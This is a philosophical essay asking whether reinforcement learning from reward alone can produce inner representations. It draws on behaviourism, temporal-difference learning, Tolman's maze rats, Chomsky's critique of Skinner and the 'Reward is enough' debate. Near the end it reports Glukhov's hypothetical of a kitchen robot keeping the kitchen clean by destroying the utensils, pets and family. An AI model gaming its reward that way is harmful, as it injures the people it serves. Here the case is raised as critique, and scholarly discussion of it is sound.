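# Can reinforcement learning from reward alone produce the inner representations that cognition requires?

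## Behaviourism, reinforcement learning and the question they raise

Behaviourism is a family of doctrines in psychology and philosophy which hold that scientists can describe and explain behaviour without ultimately referring to inner mental processes. It was most popular from about the 1920s until cognitive science began to mature around 1960. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an artificial agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot's controller, learns by trial and error to increase the total reward it collects, where the reward is only a number. It took several of its main ideas from the animal experiments on which behaviourists built their case. This raises a puzzle, because behaviourism lost its influence largely when critics thought behaviour could not be explained without inner representation, yet engineers now train capable agents with a signal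 that any behaviourist would recognise.

### Three behaviourist claims

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* divides the full doctrine into three claims, any one of which a person can hold without the others. *Methodological* behaviourism is the claim that psychology is the science of behaviour, not of an inner mind distinct from behaviour. *Psychological* behaviourism is the claim that one can describe and explain behaviour without ultimate reference to mental events or internal psychological processes, because its sources lie in the environment. *Analytical* behaviourism is the claim that mental terms can and should be translated into behavioural ones. On this view, a patient's belief that she has a dental appointment at two o'clock is just a set of behavioural tendencies, including the tendency to turn up at two.

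The psychological claim matters most here. A scientist could accept the methodological rule and study only behaviour while granting that animals have inner states. The analytical claim concerns what people mean by "belief", which training an agent cannot settle. But the psychological claim is false if some behaviour cannot be adequately explained without inner representation.

The standard illustration is a hungry rat in a chamber with a light and a lever. If pressing the lever while the light is on brings food, the rat becomes more likely to press when it is next hungry and the light is on. The light is the stimulus, the press is the response, the food is the reinforcement, and the series of such trials is the rat's learning history. A psychological behaviourist explains a later press in these terms, without referring to what the rat takes the light to mean.

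The principle behind the example is older than the name "behaviourism", which John B. Watson coined for the programme he launched in 1913. In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in "puzzle boxes" that opened when the cat did the right thing, such as clawing at a string. The cats escaped faster over successive trials, in one case in 6 or 7 seconds, down from 300. From experiments like these Thorndike drew his law of effect, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* quotes in his 1911 wording. When an animal responds to the same situation in several ways, the responses closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with that situation, and so more likely to recur in it. Discomfort weakens the connection, and the greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change.

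"Satisfaction" is an awkward word for a behaviourist because it sounds like an inner state. The later notion of a reinforcer avoids this problem, because food counts as a reinforcer only if presenting it makes the response more frequent.

B. F. Skinner, the behaviourist whom philosophers discuss most, held versions of all three claims. He argued that inner states are "not relevant in a functional analysis" of behaviour, though he did not deny that thoughts exist or that things happen in the brain. If someone explains the rat's press by an inner act of classifying the light, Skinner would say they have explained one piece of behaviour by another, and that the inner act must itself be explained, ultimately by the environment. Other behaviourists were less strict. Clark Hull placed "intervening variables" such as drive and habit strength between stimulus and response, and Edward Tolman even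 proposed maps in the head. So the dispute was about what kind of thing goes on inside an animal and whether an explanation of behaviour needs it, not about whether anything goes on there at all.

### How reward trains an agent

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, define their subject as learning what to do so as to maximise a numerical reward signal. At each step the agent observes its surroundings and selects an action. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a reward and a new observation. For an artificial rat, the observation might be "light on", the action "press", and the reward 1 when a pellet arrives and 0 otherwise. The agent's *policy* is the rule that maps what it has observed to its next action. Sutton and Barto note that a policy corresponds to what a psychologist would call a set of stimulus–response associations,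 though it may also involve considerable computation.

Reward gives an agent less information than it would get in supervised learning, the most common form of machine learning, where each training example comes with the correct answer. A reward of 0 does not show which other action would have earned 1, so the agent has to find out by trying. It must sometimes take actions that do not look best, because an artificial rat that never presses the lever will never discover what the lever does.

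Reward also tends to arrive late. A chess program might get +1 for a win and 0 for every move before it, which leaves open which of forty moves deserved the credit. The usual remedy begins with the *discounted return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counted for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount rate, a number from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step contributes 0.81. The *value* of a situation, written V(s), is the return the agent can expect from there on if it follows its policy. A situation that offers no reward can still have a high value because reward regularly follows it.

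The agent has no direct access to values and must estimate them. *Temporal-difference learning* does so by comparing successive estimates. After moving from situation s to situation s′ and receiving reward r, the agent revises its estimate for s:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The term in square brackets is the temporal-difference error. It is the gap between the old estimate, V(s), and a slightly better-informed one, which is the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the new state. The step size α (alpha) sets how much of the gap each update closes.

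Take the artificial rat again, with two situations: "lever", where the light is on and the lever within reach, and "tray", where a pellet has dropped. Pressing leads from lever to tray with no reward. Eating yields a reward of 1 and ends the trial. Let both values start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. On the first trial nothing happens to the value of "lever", since the press earned nothing and "tray" still has value 0, but eating raises the value of "tray" to 0.5. On the second trial the press produces this update:

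V(lever) = 0 + 0.5 × [0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0] = 0.225

"Lever" has gained value although pressing has never directly produced a reward. Its value is 0.45 after the third press and approaches 0.9 with more trials, while the value of "tray" approaches 1. Value spreads backwards from the food to whatever reliably leads to it. An agent that prefers actions leading to situations of higher value now has a reason to press before any pellet is in sight. Other methods skip the estimates and adjust the policy directly, so that actions followed by more reward become more probable.

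### Tables and networks

The simplest way for an agent to store its values is in a table, with one number for each situation. Sutton and Barto give the example of a program that learns noughts and crosses. Its table has an entry for every arrangement of the board, starting at 1 for positions it has won, 0 for those it has lost or drawn, and 0.5 for the rest. After each ordinary move, the program shifts the number for the earlier position towards the number for the later one. Over many games against a short-sighted opponent, it learns to set traps several moves deep. It does this without modelling the opponent or searching through sequences of future moves, so behaviour that looks like planning is not by itself good evidence of planning.

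The entries in a table are independent of one another, so learning about one position doesn't change the entry for its mirror image. Somebody also has to decide in advance what the rows are. In the rat example, the designer supplied "light on" as a category, so the agent never had to pick it out for itself. Sutton and Barto acknowledge that, apart from one short discussion, their book takes as given the signal that conveys the state of the environment to the agent, and covers only what the agent should do with it.

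Tables also quickly become impractical as problems grow. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, and no program will ever visit more than a tiny fraction of them. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro combined the same learning rule with an artificial neural network, and according to Sutton and Barto, his program eventually played better than the best human players. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, transforms it, and passes the result on. The last layer produces a value or a choice of action. Training makes small changes to the weights. Because the network uses the same weights for every position, learning from one position also changes its response to similar ones.

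The designer of such a network chooses its inputs and outputs, but training determines what the intermediate layers compute. If the artificial rat's network receives raw camera pixels instead of the label "light on", it must learn to respond differently to lit and unlit scenes. Because the intermediate layers can take any form that raises reward, a reward-trained network might develop inner states that no table has. This is not guaranteed, since many different internal arrangements may produce the same reward, and some may be little better than a compressed table.

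The field's vocabulary can hide how open this question is. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, for instance, describes deep reinforcement learning as using networks to "parameterize internal representations" of states, actions, values or policies. Engineers commonly use "representation" in this way for any pattern of activity in a layer, which is a less demanding sense than behaviourism's critics had in mind. In the engineers' sense, even an untrained network has representations.

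### Models, probes and interventions

The noughts-and-crosses program was *model-free* with respect to its opponent because it had no component that predicted what the opponent would do. A *model-based* agent has such a component for its environment and uses it to work out the consequences of actions before taking them. Sutton and Barto illustrate the difference with a rat in a maze. A left turn and then a right turn lead to a box with a reward of 4, while two right turns lead to a box with a reward of 3. After enough practice, both kinds of agent go left and then right. Suppose the rat is then placed directly in the left-right box and finds that the reward there has dropped to 1. A model-based agent can combine this with its knowledge of the layout and take two right turns on its next run. A model-free agent has only its stored values for each turn, and must walk the old route again, perhaps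 many times, before those values fall enough for it to switch.

"Model-free" means that the designer did not build in a model of the environment. A large network may still learn one in training, and researchers have to examine the network's internal representations to find out whether it has.

One tool for this is the *probe*, a small classifier trained to detect a given fact from a network's internal activity. A researcher might record the activity of a middle layer in the artificial rat's network over thousands of camera images, train a probe to tell from that activity alone whether the light was on, and test it on new images. If the probe succeeds, that layer contains information about the light. But the pixels also contained this information, and the network may not use it.

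The other tool is the *intervention*, in which the researcher changes the internal activity and checks whether behaviour changes as predicted. She might show the agent an unlit scene, overwrite the middle layer's activity with the pattern typical of lit scenes, and see whether the agent presses the lever. If it does, that pattern helps to control the pressing, which a probe alone could not show.

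### From conditioning to training

Reinforcement learning draws heavily on the psychology of conditioning, as Sutton and Barto acknowledge at length. Its combination of search and memory comes from the law of effect. The agent tries various actions and links those that worked to the situations in which they worked. Temporal-difference learning comes partly from the idea of a secondary reinforcer, a stimulus that becomes reinforcing because it has accompanied food or another primary reward, much as "lever" acquired value above. Engineers also borrowed shaping, Skinner's technique of rewarding closer and closer approximations to the behaviour he wanted, which he and his colleagues used to teach a pigeon to bowl.

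Reinforcement learning researchers did not adopt behaviourism's doctrine, which is a thesis about explanation, whereas reinforcement learning is a method of training. An engineer who trains an agent with reward does not need to care whether its inner workings are relevant to a functional analysis, and she will add memory, a model of the environment or a planner if that improves the score. Even the simplest temporal-difference learner stores predictions of future reward, which is more than Skinner would have wanted in an explanation. Sutton and Barto count planning and environment models as part of their subject, and place them on "the more cognitive side of mental functioning".

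The success of reinforcement learning therefore does not vindicate behaviourism. A reward-trained agent might have many inner representations. Its training history would explain how it acquired them, but an explanation of its next action might still have to mention them. Skinner would answer that the action is ultimately explained by the history. His critics would say that the explanation depends on how the agent represents its situation, and that two agents with the same history could represent it differently.

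Some leading AI researchers hold that reinforcement learning can solve any suitably framed learning problem, but how well an agent performs does not show what happens inside it. The question is whether training on reward alone can give an agent states that stand for things in its surroundings, that guide its actions because they stand for those things, and that can be wrong. The question is also whether such training can lead the agent to take a stimulus as one kind of thing rather than another, depending on its other states. The alternative is that training on reward produces only a very large number of Thorndike's connections between situation and response.

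## The argument that behaviour cannot be explained without inner states

George Graham, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on behaviourism, singles out one criticism as the deepest reason for its decline. Critics argued that what people do depends more on how they represent their surroundings and their past than on what has actually rewarded them. Even if this is right about people, it does not follow that a machine trained by reward must lack something cognition requires. That conclusion needs an extra premise, which the case against behaviourism does not supply.

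### The ice-cream example

Graham imagines that other people have repeatedly rewarded him for pointing to ice cream or eating it. On a simple behaviourist account, he should point to the next scoop he meets. Graham argues that this history of reward is "impotent" if he doesn't see the scoop as ice cream, or if he knows what it is and wants to hide that from others.

Suppose a diner with this history sees the scoop next to a sausage and takes it for mashed potato. The diner doesn't point to it, even though the ice cream is there and the history is unchanged. A behaviourist can answer that the stimulus is the pattern of light that reaches the eye. This pattern resembles those that used to accompany potato, so the ordinary laws of conditioning predict that the diner will treat the scoop as potato.

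The critic can get round this answer by holding the light constant. The diner is served the same scoop on the same plate on two days, but on the second day is told beforehand that the kitchen is serving potato. The behaviourist now has to count the remark as part of the stimulus, or of the recent history. But a printed menu, the sight of the cook with a potato masher, or a word in French to a diner who knows French would have had the same effect. These events have no obvious physical feature in common, but each leads the diner to think the scoop is potato. It is hard to see how anyone could list the events that prevent the pointing without referring to that thought.

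This argument isn't a proof, because Skinner would say that some function, however complicated, leads from the whole history to the response, so an explanation can skip whatever lies in between. But saying that such a function exists does not yet explain a case like this one. Graham's claim is also fairly moderate. He grants that reinforcement history is a factor in what people do, and says only that representation can partly disengage behaviour from it.

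### Why a belief has no behaviour of its own

In the other half of the example, the diner recognises the ice cream but keeps quiet about it. A diner who wants everyone to have some will point to it, while one who believes the same thing about the scoop but wants it all will not. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach generalised this kind of case into an argument against analytical behaviourism.

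For a behaviourist, a patient's belief that her dental appointment is at two consists of tendencies such as turning up on time. But she will turn up only if she wants to keep the appointment. If she dreads the drill, the same belief may send her to the cinema instead. The behaviourist therefore has to say that she tends to turn up at two if she wants to see the dentist, and "wants" is a mental word. Translating "wants" into behaviour doesn't help, because a desire to see the dentist brings her there at two only if she believes that the appointment is at two. Schlosser, in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, notes that philosophers commonly treat this circle as the most devastating problem for behaviourism, partly because it makes the view fail on its own terms.

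Schlosser thinks a behaviourist can escape the circle, however, by borrowing a device from functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever inner state plays a certain causal role. The device, called a Ramsey sentence, replaces every mental term with a variable. A crude one for the patient would run:

*There are internal states x and y such that hearing the receptionist say "two o'clock" tends to cause x, a decaying tooth tends to cause y, and x and y together tend to cause turning up at two.*

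The patient has the belief if she is in state x, and the desire if she is in state y. The sentence that specifies these states contains no mental words and defines the belief and the desire together, so neither has to be defined first. Schlosser argues that a behaviourist may use such sentences if x and y are the physical properties that underlie the patient's behavioural tendencies, as a glass's molecular structure underlies its fragility.

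This seems right as far as it goes, but a behaviourist who takes this route has accepted that inner states interact to produce behaviour, and can dispute only whether those states represent anything. Schlosser thinks this is the main remaining difference between behaviourism and functionalism, and he sides against the behaviourists, arguing that they cannot account for the contents of desires and intentions, or for inner speech and mental imagery.

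Braddon-Mitchell (1998), in *Behaviourism, analytic*, considers a different objection the most telling. If Brad keeps behaving jealously, we might suppose that jealousy is the cause, though he could instead be practising for a part in a Jacobean tragedy. But if his jealousy is his tendency to behave that way, it can't cause the tendency, because nothing causes itself. An analytical behaviourist therefore can't say, as we ordinarily want to, that one inner cause rather than another is producing Brad's behaviour.

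A psychological behaviourist is less exposed to all this, because she can give up on translation and drop the word "belief" from her science. But she still has to predict whether the patient goes to the dentist or the cinema, and any good prediction has to track both when the patient thinks the appointment is and what the patient wants, which vary independently.

### Rats that learned a maze without food

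Animal experiments pointed the same way, including some by psychologists who counted themselves as behaviourists. In 1930 Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik published a study of hungry rats in a maze made of 14 T-shaped units. On each trial they put a rat in the start box and let it find its own way to the end, and they recorded its errors. The groups differed only in when they found food there:

| Group | Food at the end of the maze | Errors over 17 days |
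|---|---|---|
| Always rewarded | Every day | Fell steadily |
| Never rewarded | Never | Fell a little |
| Rewarded late | From day 11 onwards | Fell a little at first, then dropped sharply on day 12 |

According to Ormrod (2008), the late-rewarded rats caught up with the rats that had found food all along and then surpassed them. Macmillan's *Latent Learning* draws the usual conclusion in the caption to its error curves, that the sudden improvement on day 12 shows how much these rats had already learned about the maze.

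The inference is a good one, because a single day with food is very little time to learn a route through 14 units. The rats must have learned much of the layout during the ten days without food, even though they made about as many errors in those days as the rats that never found food. Tolman called this *latent learning*, a term that separates what an animal has learned from what it does. Something in the rats had changed before their performance showed it, and the change began to affect their performance once they had a reason to reach the end.

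A simple temporal-difference learner would not have managed this. With no reward anywhere in the maze and every value starting at 0, each update comes to

V(s) = 0 + α[0 + γ × 0 − 0] = 0

and ten days of wandering leave the agent exactly where it began. Once food appears, value spreads back by only one position per run, so it would need about as many runs as the maze has units to reach the start. An agent that had spent the ten days storing which turn leads where could work out the route as soon as it found the food. The rats behaved more like the agent with the stored layout.

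The experiment is less clear evidence that learning needs no reinforcement, though many textbooks say it proves this. The rats without food improved somewhat, and something other than food may have been rewarding them. Noam Chomsky (1959), in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, describes theorists making this reply to an earlier experiment of the same type by Blodgett. They believed that reward works by reducing a drive such as hunger, so they proposed a drive to explore, which wandering through the maze would reduce. Chomsky answers that if the only evidence for the drive is that the animal learned, the claim that learning requires reward is empty. He also quotes a 1956 survey of learning theory by E. R. Hilgard, who saw "no longer any doubt" that latent learning occurs under suitable conditions.

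Even if exploring was its own reward, explaining the rats' behaviour still requires an inner state. A reward for exploring would favour blind alleys as much as correct turns. It could explain why the rats learned the maze, but not why they could use what they had learned to reach food once it appeared.

Reading too much modern psychology into the result would be a mistake. *Ambivalent Tolman* argues that Tolman's early talk of purposes and cognitions was meant to repair problems within behaviourism, and that treating him as a cognitive psychologist before his time is anachronistic, though his loose wording encouraged it. The experiment also does not show what form the stored information took. A chain of associations, each linking one junction to the next, might have served the rats as well as a map would.

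### Chomsky against Skinner

In his 1957 book *Verbal Behavior*, Skinner tried to explain human conversation by the same laws as the behaviour of rats in mazes. Chomsky's review of the book became one of the most damaging attacks on behaviourism. Chomsky argues that Skinner's terms are fairly clear in the laboratory but lose their meaning outside it. In their laboratory senses, "stimulus", "response" and "reinforcement" cover almost nothing that people say, and when Skinner stretches them to cover more, they become substitutes for the ordinary mental words he wanted to replace.

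One of Chomsky's examples is a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch". Skinner would say that subtle properties of the painting control this response. But the person might have said instead that the painting clashes with the wallpaper or is hanging too low, or might have brought up last summer's camping trip. Skinner has to name a different property as the stimulus for each remark, and as Chomsky puts it, "We identify the stimulus when we hear the response." The supposed cause is then whatever the viewer happened to notice or think about, rather than an object on the wall that an experimenter can measure in advance, and this is very close to what critics of behaviourism mean by interpretation.

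Chomsky finds the same problem with reinforcement. A laboratory rat receives a pellet, but in *Verbal Behavior* a writer's reinforcement may come from readers centuries later, and people can find it reinforcing to describe things that have not happened. Chomsky concludes that "X is reinforced by Y" has become another way of saying that X wants or likes Y. Keeping to the stricter meaning can lead to absurd results. Skinner says people respond properly to a threat because similar threats have preceded injury. Chomsky points out that this would mean nobody should respond properly to "Your money or your life" unless they had been killed before.

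Chomsky's best-known argument is about novelty. Newspaper readers understand countless sentences that are not physically similar to any they have come across before, and they notice misprints in them. Chomsky argues that a behaviourist who says readers "generalise" from familiar sentences only renames the problem, because no simple measure of similarity connects the new sentences to the old ones. He proposes that each speaker has an internal grammar, a system of rules that generates the sentences of the language. Children acquire it remarkably quickly, and without the careful shaping that Skinner's theory seems to require. A child of immigrants may pick up fluent speech from other children in the street, while the parents never quite master the language despite their motivation and practice. Graham extends the point beyond language, arguing that what people can do often goes beyond anything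 their history of reinforcement could have determined.

Skinner's defenders did not accept this. Chomsky wrote in 1967 that he knew of no attempt to answer his criticisms. MacCorquodale (1970) published a rebuttal, *On Chomsky's review of Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, in the behaviourist *Journal of the Experimental Analysis of Behavior*. Palmer (2006) was still complaining in *On Chomsky's Appraisal of Skinner's Verbal Behavior* that Chomsky would not acknowledge the review's errors and had badly misunderstood Skinner's place in science.

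Parts of the review help the behaviourists' case. Much of its experimental evidence, including the evidence on latent learning, counts against the theory that all reward reduces a drive, and Chomsky mentions in passing that Skinner rejected that theory. Chomsky also allows that reinforcement "undoubtedly plays a significant role" in maintaining verbal behaviour. On how children acquire language, he says that neither evidence nor argument supports any specific claim about how much comes from the environment's feedback and how much from the child. His 1959 proposal that children have an innate capacity for grammar was therefore speculative, as he acknowledged.

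These concessions weaken the case that reward can't teach language, but they give much less support to the behaviourist's hope of explaining behaviour without inner states. No matter how the viewer learned to talk about paintings, a psychologist who wants to know why he said "Dutch" and not "too low" still has to ask what he was attending to.

Some philosophers who had favoured behaviourism came to agree. In a paper published in English in 1949, Carl Hempel claimed that one can translate every meaningful psychological statement into statements about physical behaviour. By 1966 he thought that to describe patterns of behaviour "we need not only a suitable behavioristic vocabulary, but psychological terms as well". Hempel's change of mind is not itself an argument against behaviourism, and the psychologist Paul Meehl observed that theories in his field tend to disappear because researchers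 lose interest in them, not because anyone decisively refutes them. But Hempel's later view is now the common one. According to Gallistel (1998), in *Behaviourism, methodological and scientific*, nearly all experimental psychologists still accept that their data must be publicly observable, but few now hold that psychology should do without inner processes.

### From animals to machines

Gallistel also lists what radical behaviourists assumed about learning: that no innate principles guide it, that one general-purpose process does all of it, and that it consists of changes in the relation between stimuli and responses. Many of these ideas, he notes, remain influential in connectionism, which models the mind with artificial neural networks. A network trained by reward looks even closer to the behaviourist picture, so one might suspect that it inherits the behaviourist's problem. Put as an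 argument, the suspicion runs:

1. Cognition requires inner representational and interpretative activity.
2. Reward acts only on behaviour.
3. What is shaped only through behaviour cannot acquire such activity.

Therefore, reward alone cannot yield cognition.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

Nearly every objection to behaviourism supports premise 1. But the examples of the ice cream, the dental appointment, the maze and the painting show only that we can't *explain* what people and rats do without inner states. Premise 1 also claims that anything with cognition must have such states, and that the states must be representations. This is plausible, at least for behaviour as flexible as ours, but radical enactivists such as Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin reject it because their accounts of cognition don't include mental representations.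 If they are right, premise 1 is false and the argument about reward fails.

Premise 1 also leaves out conscious experience, which is the basis of a separate objection to behaviourism. Someone in pain winces and pulls away, but also feels something dull or sharp, and it seems that a creature could show all the same behaviour while feeling nothing. U. T. Place, who was otherwise sympathetic to behaviourism, accepted that these felt qualities are neither behaviour nor tendencies to behave. Finding representations in a reward-trained agent would not settle whether it feels anything. A robot might have an inner state that stands for damage to its arm, makes it protect the arm, and is sometimes mistaken, and we could still ask whether the robot feels pain.

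Premise 2 is true of what a reward depends on but false of what it changes. A reward normally depends on what the agent does and what happens as a result, not on the agent's representations. Two agents that always act alike will therefore collect the same reward in the same circumstances, whatever goes on inside them. But the reward changes the agent internally. In a neural network, it changes the weights between units, and behaviour changes only because the weights do. Skinner could hardly have objected to this, since he wrote that the organism "is not empty" and that what happens to it today affects how it behaves tomorrow.

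So the argument depends on premise 3, and the case against behaviourism gives it little support. Behaviourism concerns what an explanation may leave out, whereas premise 3 concerns what a process can produce. Gluten forms in dough even if the recipe doesn't mention it, and a training method that mentions only actions and rewards may likewise produce an agent with many inner states. Even if Skinner was wrong to leave representations out of his account of the rat, rewarding the rat may still have helped to produce them.

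Premise 3, taken as a general principle, is also hard to reconcile with evolution. Natural selection favours nervous systems for what they make animals do, and an animal's representations affect its number of offspring only through its body and behaviour. Anyone who accepts premise 1 and thinks that animals with cognition evolved has to accept that selection through behaviour can produce representation. Evolution differs from reinforcement learning in that it had vast stretches of time and worked on whole populations of living bodies, so the comparison shows only that shaping a system through its behaviour does not in principle prevent it from developing representations.

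A more cautious version of premise 3 has better support. More than one combination of belief and desire could explain the dental patient's trip to the surgery at two o'clock. She may want her tooth fixed, or she may think the dentist's receptionist goes off duty at ten past and hope to catch him. A reward for turning up at two would strengthen both combinations equally. Graham similarly says that a history of reinforcement is often too poor to determine *uniquely* what people do. This implies that reward does not guarantee any particular inner state, and perhaps not any representation at all, but it leaves open whether reward can produce one.

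Chomsky doesn't quite support premise 3 either. He writes that to predict what a complex "organism (or machine)" will do, one would expect to need knowledge of its internal structure, which he describes as the joint product of what is inborn, how the organism matures, and its past experience. Experience can therefore help to build the structure that he accuses Skinner of ignoring. He doubts that experience does this unaided, given how much a child knows after so few years. An artificial agent also starts with some structure, because its designers choose its sensors, network layout and learning rule. They can also give it far more trials than any child gets. If such an agent turned out to contain a grammar or a map, someone who shares Chomsky's view could reasonably ask how much of it came from the reward and how much from the designers.

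## What "reward alone" can mean

How much of an agent's inner structure comes from reward depends on what else is allowed to shape it. People who argue over whether reward is enough often make different assumptions about this, and they use "reward alone" in at least four senses. An artificial rat in a maze shows how much these senses differ.

The rat has a camera. At every junction it turns left or right, and a sensor in a tray at the end of the maze sends it a reward of 1 when the rat finds food there. As in Tolman and Honzik's experiment, the tray stays empty for the first ten days. Two of the junctions look identical, but the rat must turn left at one and right at the other to reach the tray.

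### Four agents in one maze

On the narrowest reading, *reward as strengthening*, all reward does is make a response more likely when the same stimulus recurs, as in Thorndike's law of effect. The designer gives the rat a fixed list of camera views, and for each view the rat has a tendency to turn each way. During the ten empty days nothing strengthens any turn, so the rat learns nothing. Even with food in the tray, it can't master the two lookalike junctions, because they share one view and so one set of tendencies. It can do no better there than turn at random, which takes it the right way at both junctions on a quarter of its runs.

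An engineer is more likely to mean *reward as the only training signal*. The rat now has a neural network that receives raw pixels, and its designer has wired it so that activity from one step feeds into the next. Every change to the weights derives from reward. Nobody shows the rat the correct turn or trains it to predict the next image, though it may learn to predict its future reward, as a temporal-difference learner does. Such a network could learn to remember passing the first lookalike junction, because doing so brings more food.

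What this rat learns during the days without reward depends on its earlier training. If its network is new, the only information it gets from reward is that there is none. But if the designer has already trained it in thousands of other mazes where the food came late, exploring those mazes and remembering their layouts would have led to more reward. The rat could then store the layout of a new maze in the network's activity, which changes from moment to moment even when the weights don't. It would learn the new maze without reward, using an ability it had acquired through reward in the earlier ones.

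*Reward as the only goal* is much more permissive, because the rat may learn by any method as long as it serves reward. It might predict what its camera will show after a left turn, and adjust its weights when the actual image differs. This works just as well on days without food. By day 11 the rat may have a good model of the maze, which it can use to plan its next run once it has found food in the tray. If a researcher then found a map in its network, the map would have come from learning on prediction errors, though reward would explain why it was useful.

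On the remaining reading, *reward as outer selection*, reward determines which designs survive. A programmer builds a thousand simulated rats with different wiring, counts the food each collects over its lifetime, copies the best with small random changes and deletes the rest. Within its lifetime, a rat may learn from reward, from prediction or not at all. If food usually appears late, rats that explore early will tend to leave more copies, and after many generations the survivors may memorise any new maze they enter. Natural selection works similarly, with offspring in place of copies.

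The contested case is an agent that receives observations and has a network somebody designed, but whose only training signal is reward. Other cases are less contested. At one extreme, an agent that has only connections between fixed stimuli and responses lacks representations more or less by definition. At the other, the evolution of animals already suggests that selection can produce them. It also would not be very surprising if an agent that learned to predict its camera images picked up facts about its maze.

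A language model trained first to predict human text and then with reward fits none of these readings. The model learns from the text before it has any reward to pursue, so its imitation is not a means to reward as the only goal, though it may look like one. At that stage it learns what people knew and did rather than what follows from its own actions. If the rat had read ten thousand descriptions of maze routes before its first trial, a map in its network might come more from those descriptions than from the food.

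*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes a milder mixture of human data and reinforcement learning in the theorem-proving program AlphaProof. The program began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by reinforcement learning. This thousand-to-one ratio doesn't show how much of AlphaProof's inner structure comes from each source.

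### The reward-is-enough hypothesis

The best-known claim on behalf of reward comes from four researchers who were then at DeepMind, including Sutton. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, propose that we can understand intelligence, and abilities such as perception and language, as serving the maximisation of reward. Their argument has four steps:

1. In a rich environment, an agent can earn a lot of reward only by coping with many different demands.
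2. Coping with these demands takes perception, memory, knowledge and other abilities.
3. So behaviour that maximises reward must exhibit these abilities, even if nobody rewards them separately.
4. An agent that is good enough at learning to maximise reward will therefore acquire them.

Their main example is a squirrel whose reward is relief from hunger. It has to recognise good nuts, choose where to hide them, remember the places, and mislead other squirrels about them. The squirrel gets no reward for remembering as such, but it goes hungry if it forgets where its nuts are.

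This is a stronger claim than that reward can train any particular skill. A trainer could reward an agent each time it named an object correctly, but the trainer would first have to think of object recognition. Silver and colleagues suggest that many goals would be enough if the world is rich enough. An agent that received +1 for every round pebble it collected might have to recognise pebbles, understand tides, quarry stone and eventually set up a pebble-collecting corporation.

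They also argue that such an agent would have to learn much of what it knows. A person may be born in the Arctic or in Africa, and may face polar bears or lions, locusts or war. No brain could start with the knowledge needed for all these possible lives, so each person has to learn what their own life requires.

In Silver and colleagues' hypothesis, "reward" means the only goal. They call the hypothesis "agnostic to the nature of the agent". They also consider whether reward is too poor a signal to learn from, and answer that a good agent will use other signals as well, including predictions of what it will observe. Slides on their paper, *Reward is Enough*, from a McGill University course have a more accurate subtitle, "Interaction + Goals are enough". The hypothesis could therefore be true even if an agent trained only on reward failed to develop the abilities in question.

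Steps 1 to 3 are also about behaviour. An agent exhibits memory if it goes back to the right tree. Silver and colleagues define knowledge as "information that is internal to the agent", which may include the parameters of the function that selects its actions. By this definition, even a table of stimulus–response connections contains knowledge. They assume that the agent's capacity is limited, which excludes a table with a separate row for every possible history. But many arrangements are possible between such a table and an inner map, and the argument doesn't show which one an agent would learn.

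### What the critics get right

Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), objects that Silver and colleagues' argument is circular. They describe intelligence as an ability to achieve goals and measure success by reward, so Roitblat thinks they explain intelligence in terms of itself. He compares them to the character in Molière who says that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

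This is unfair to the hypothesis, which claims more than that reward maximisers are good at getting reward. Whether getting reward takes memory is a question of fact about the environment. It does in a maze with two lookalike junctions, for example, but not in a maze with one junction. The objection has more force against step 4, because a learner may never find a good solution even if every good solution requires memory. Steps 1 to 3 describe agents that already have one. Silver and colleagues accept that no theory guarantees how efficiently agents will learn, and that one can construct environments in which learning fails. They offer step 4 as a conjecture about powerful agents in complex environments. According to the McGill slides, most environments that reinforcement learning researchers use are "definitely NOT rich enough" to test it.

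Roitblat also argues that reward can only select from what is already there. A mouse thrown into a cave doesn't learn to fly or use sonar like a bat. Mutation and recombination supply the variants in evolution, and programmers supply the actions in reinforcement learning.

Sutton has since described a way for a network to supply its own variants, though not as a reply to Roitblat. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he explains that ordinary training gives a network random weights only at the start and gradually uses up the variety they provide. His alternative, continual backprop, keeps adding units with random weights, and further training tests whether they are useful. Random weights contain no knowledge of mazes or caves, so the source of variants doesn't have to be intelligent. Roitblat is still right that a designer can limit what there is to select, since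 a network without memory will fail at the lookalike junctions however much reward it gets.

Critics also argue that a system's abilities come mainly from what its designers build around the reward. Both sides use AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, as their leading example. Silver and colleagues stress that its only reward came from the result of each game, and that it discovered new opening sequences in Go and learned to balance influence against territory. Roitblat replies that its designers gave it the rules, a way of searching through possible moves, and an input that already consisted of board positions, so it never had to learn that it was playing a game or that it couldn't stack the stones in piles.

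Silver and colleagues can accept all this, because their hypothesis allows for built-in knowledge. A newborn gazelle, for example, may have to run from a lion before it has had time to learn about lions. But allowing for built-in knowledge limits what AlphaZero can prove. Its designers supplied the search, so its ability to look ahead is not evidence that reward produces planning. Its judgement of which positions are promising is better evidence of what reward can produce, because it came from training. To settle such cases, researchers can keep the machinery the same, change the reward, and see which inner states change with it.

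In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) disputes the word "must" in step 3. Silver and colleagues imagine a kitchen robot that has to tell clean utensils from dirty ones because it is rewarded for cleanliness. Glukhov points out that the robot could instead keep the kitchen clean by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family. It would still need perception to do this, so the general hypothesis survives, but it wouldn't need to tell clean utensils from dirty ones. The abilities an agent needs to maximise a reward therefore depend on what else it can do and what its designers forbid.

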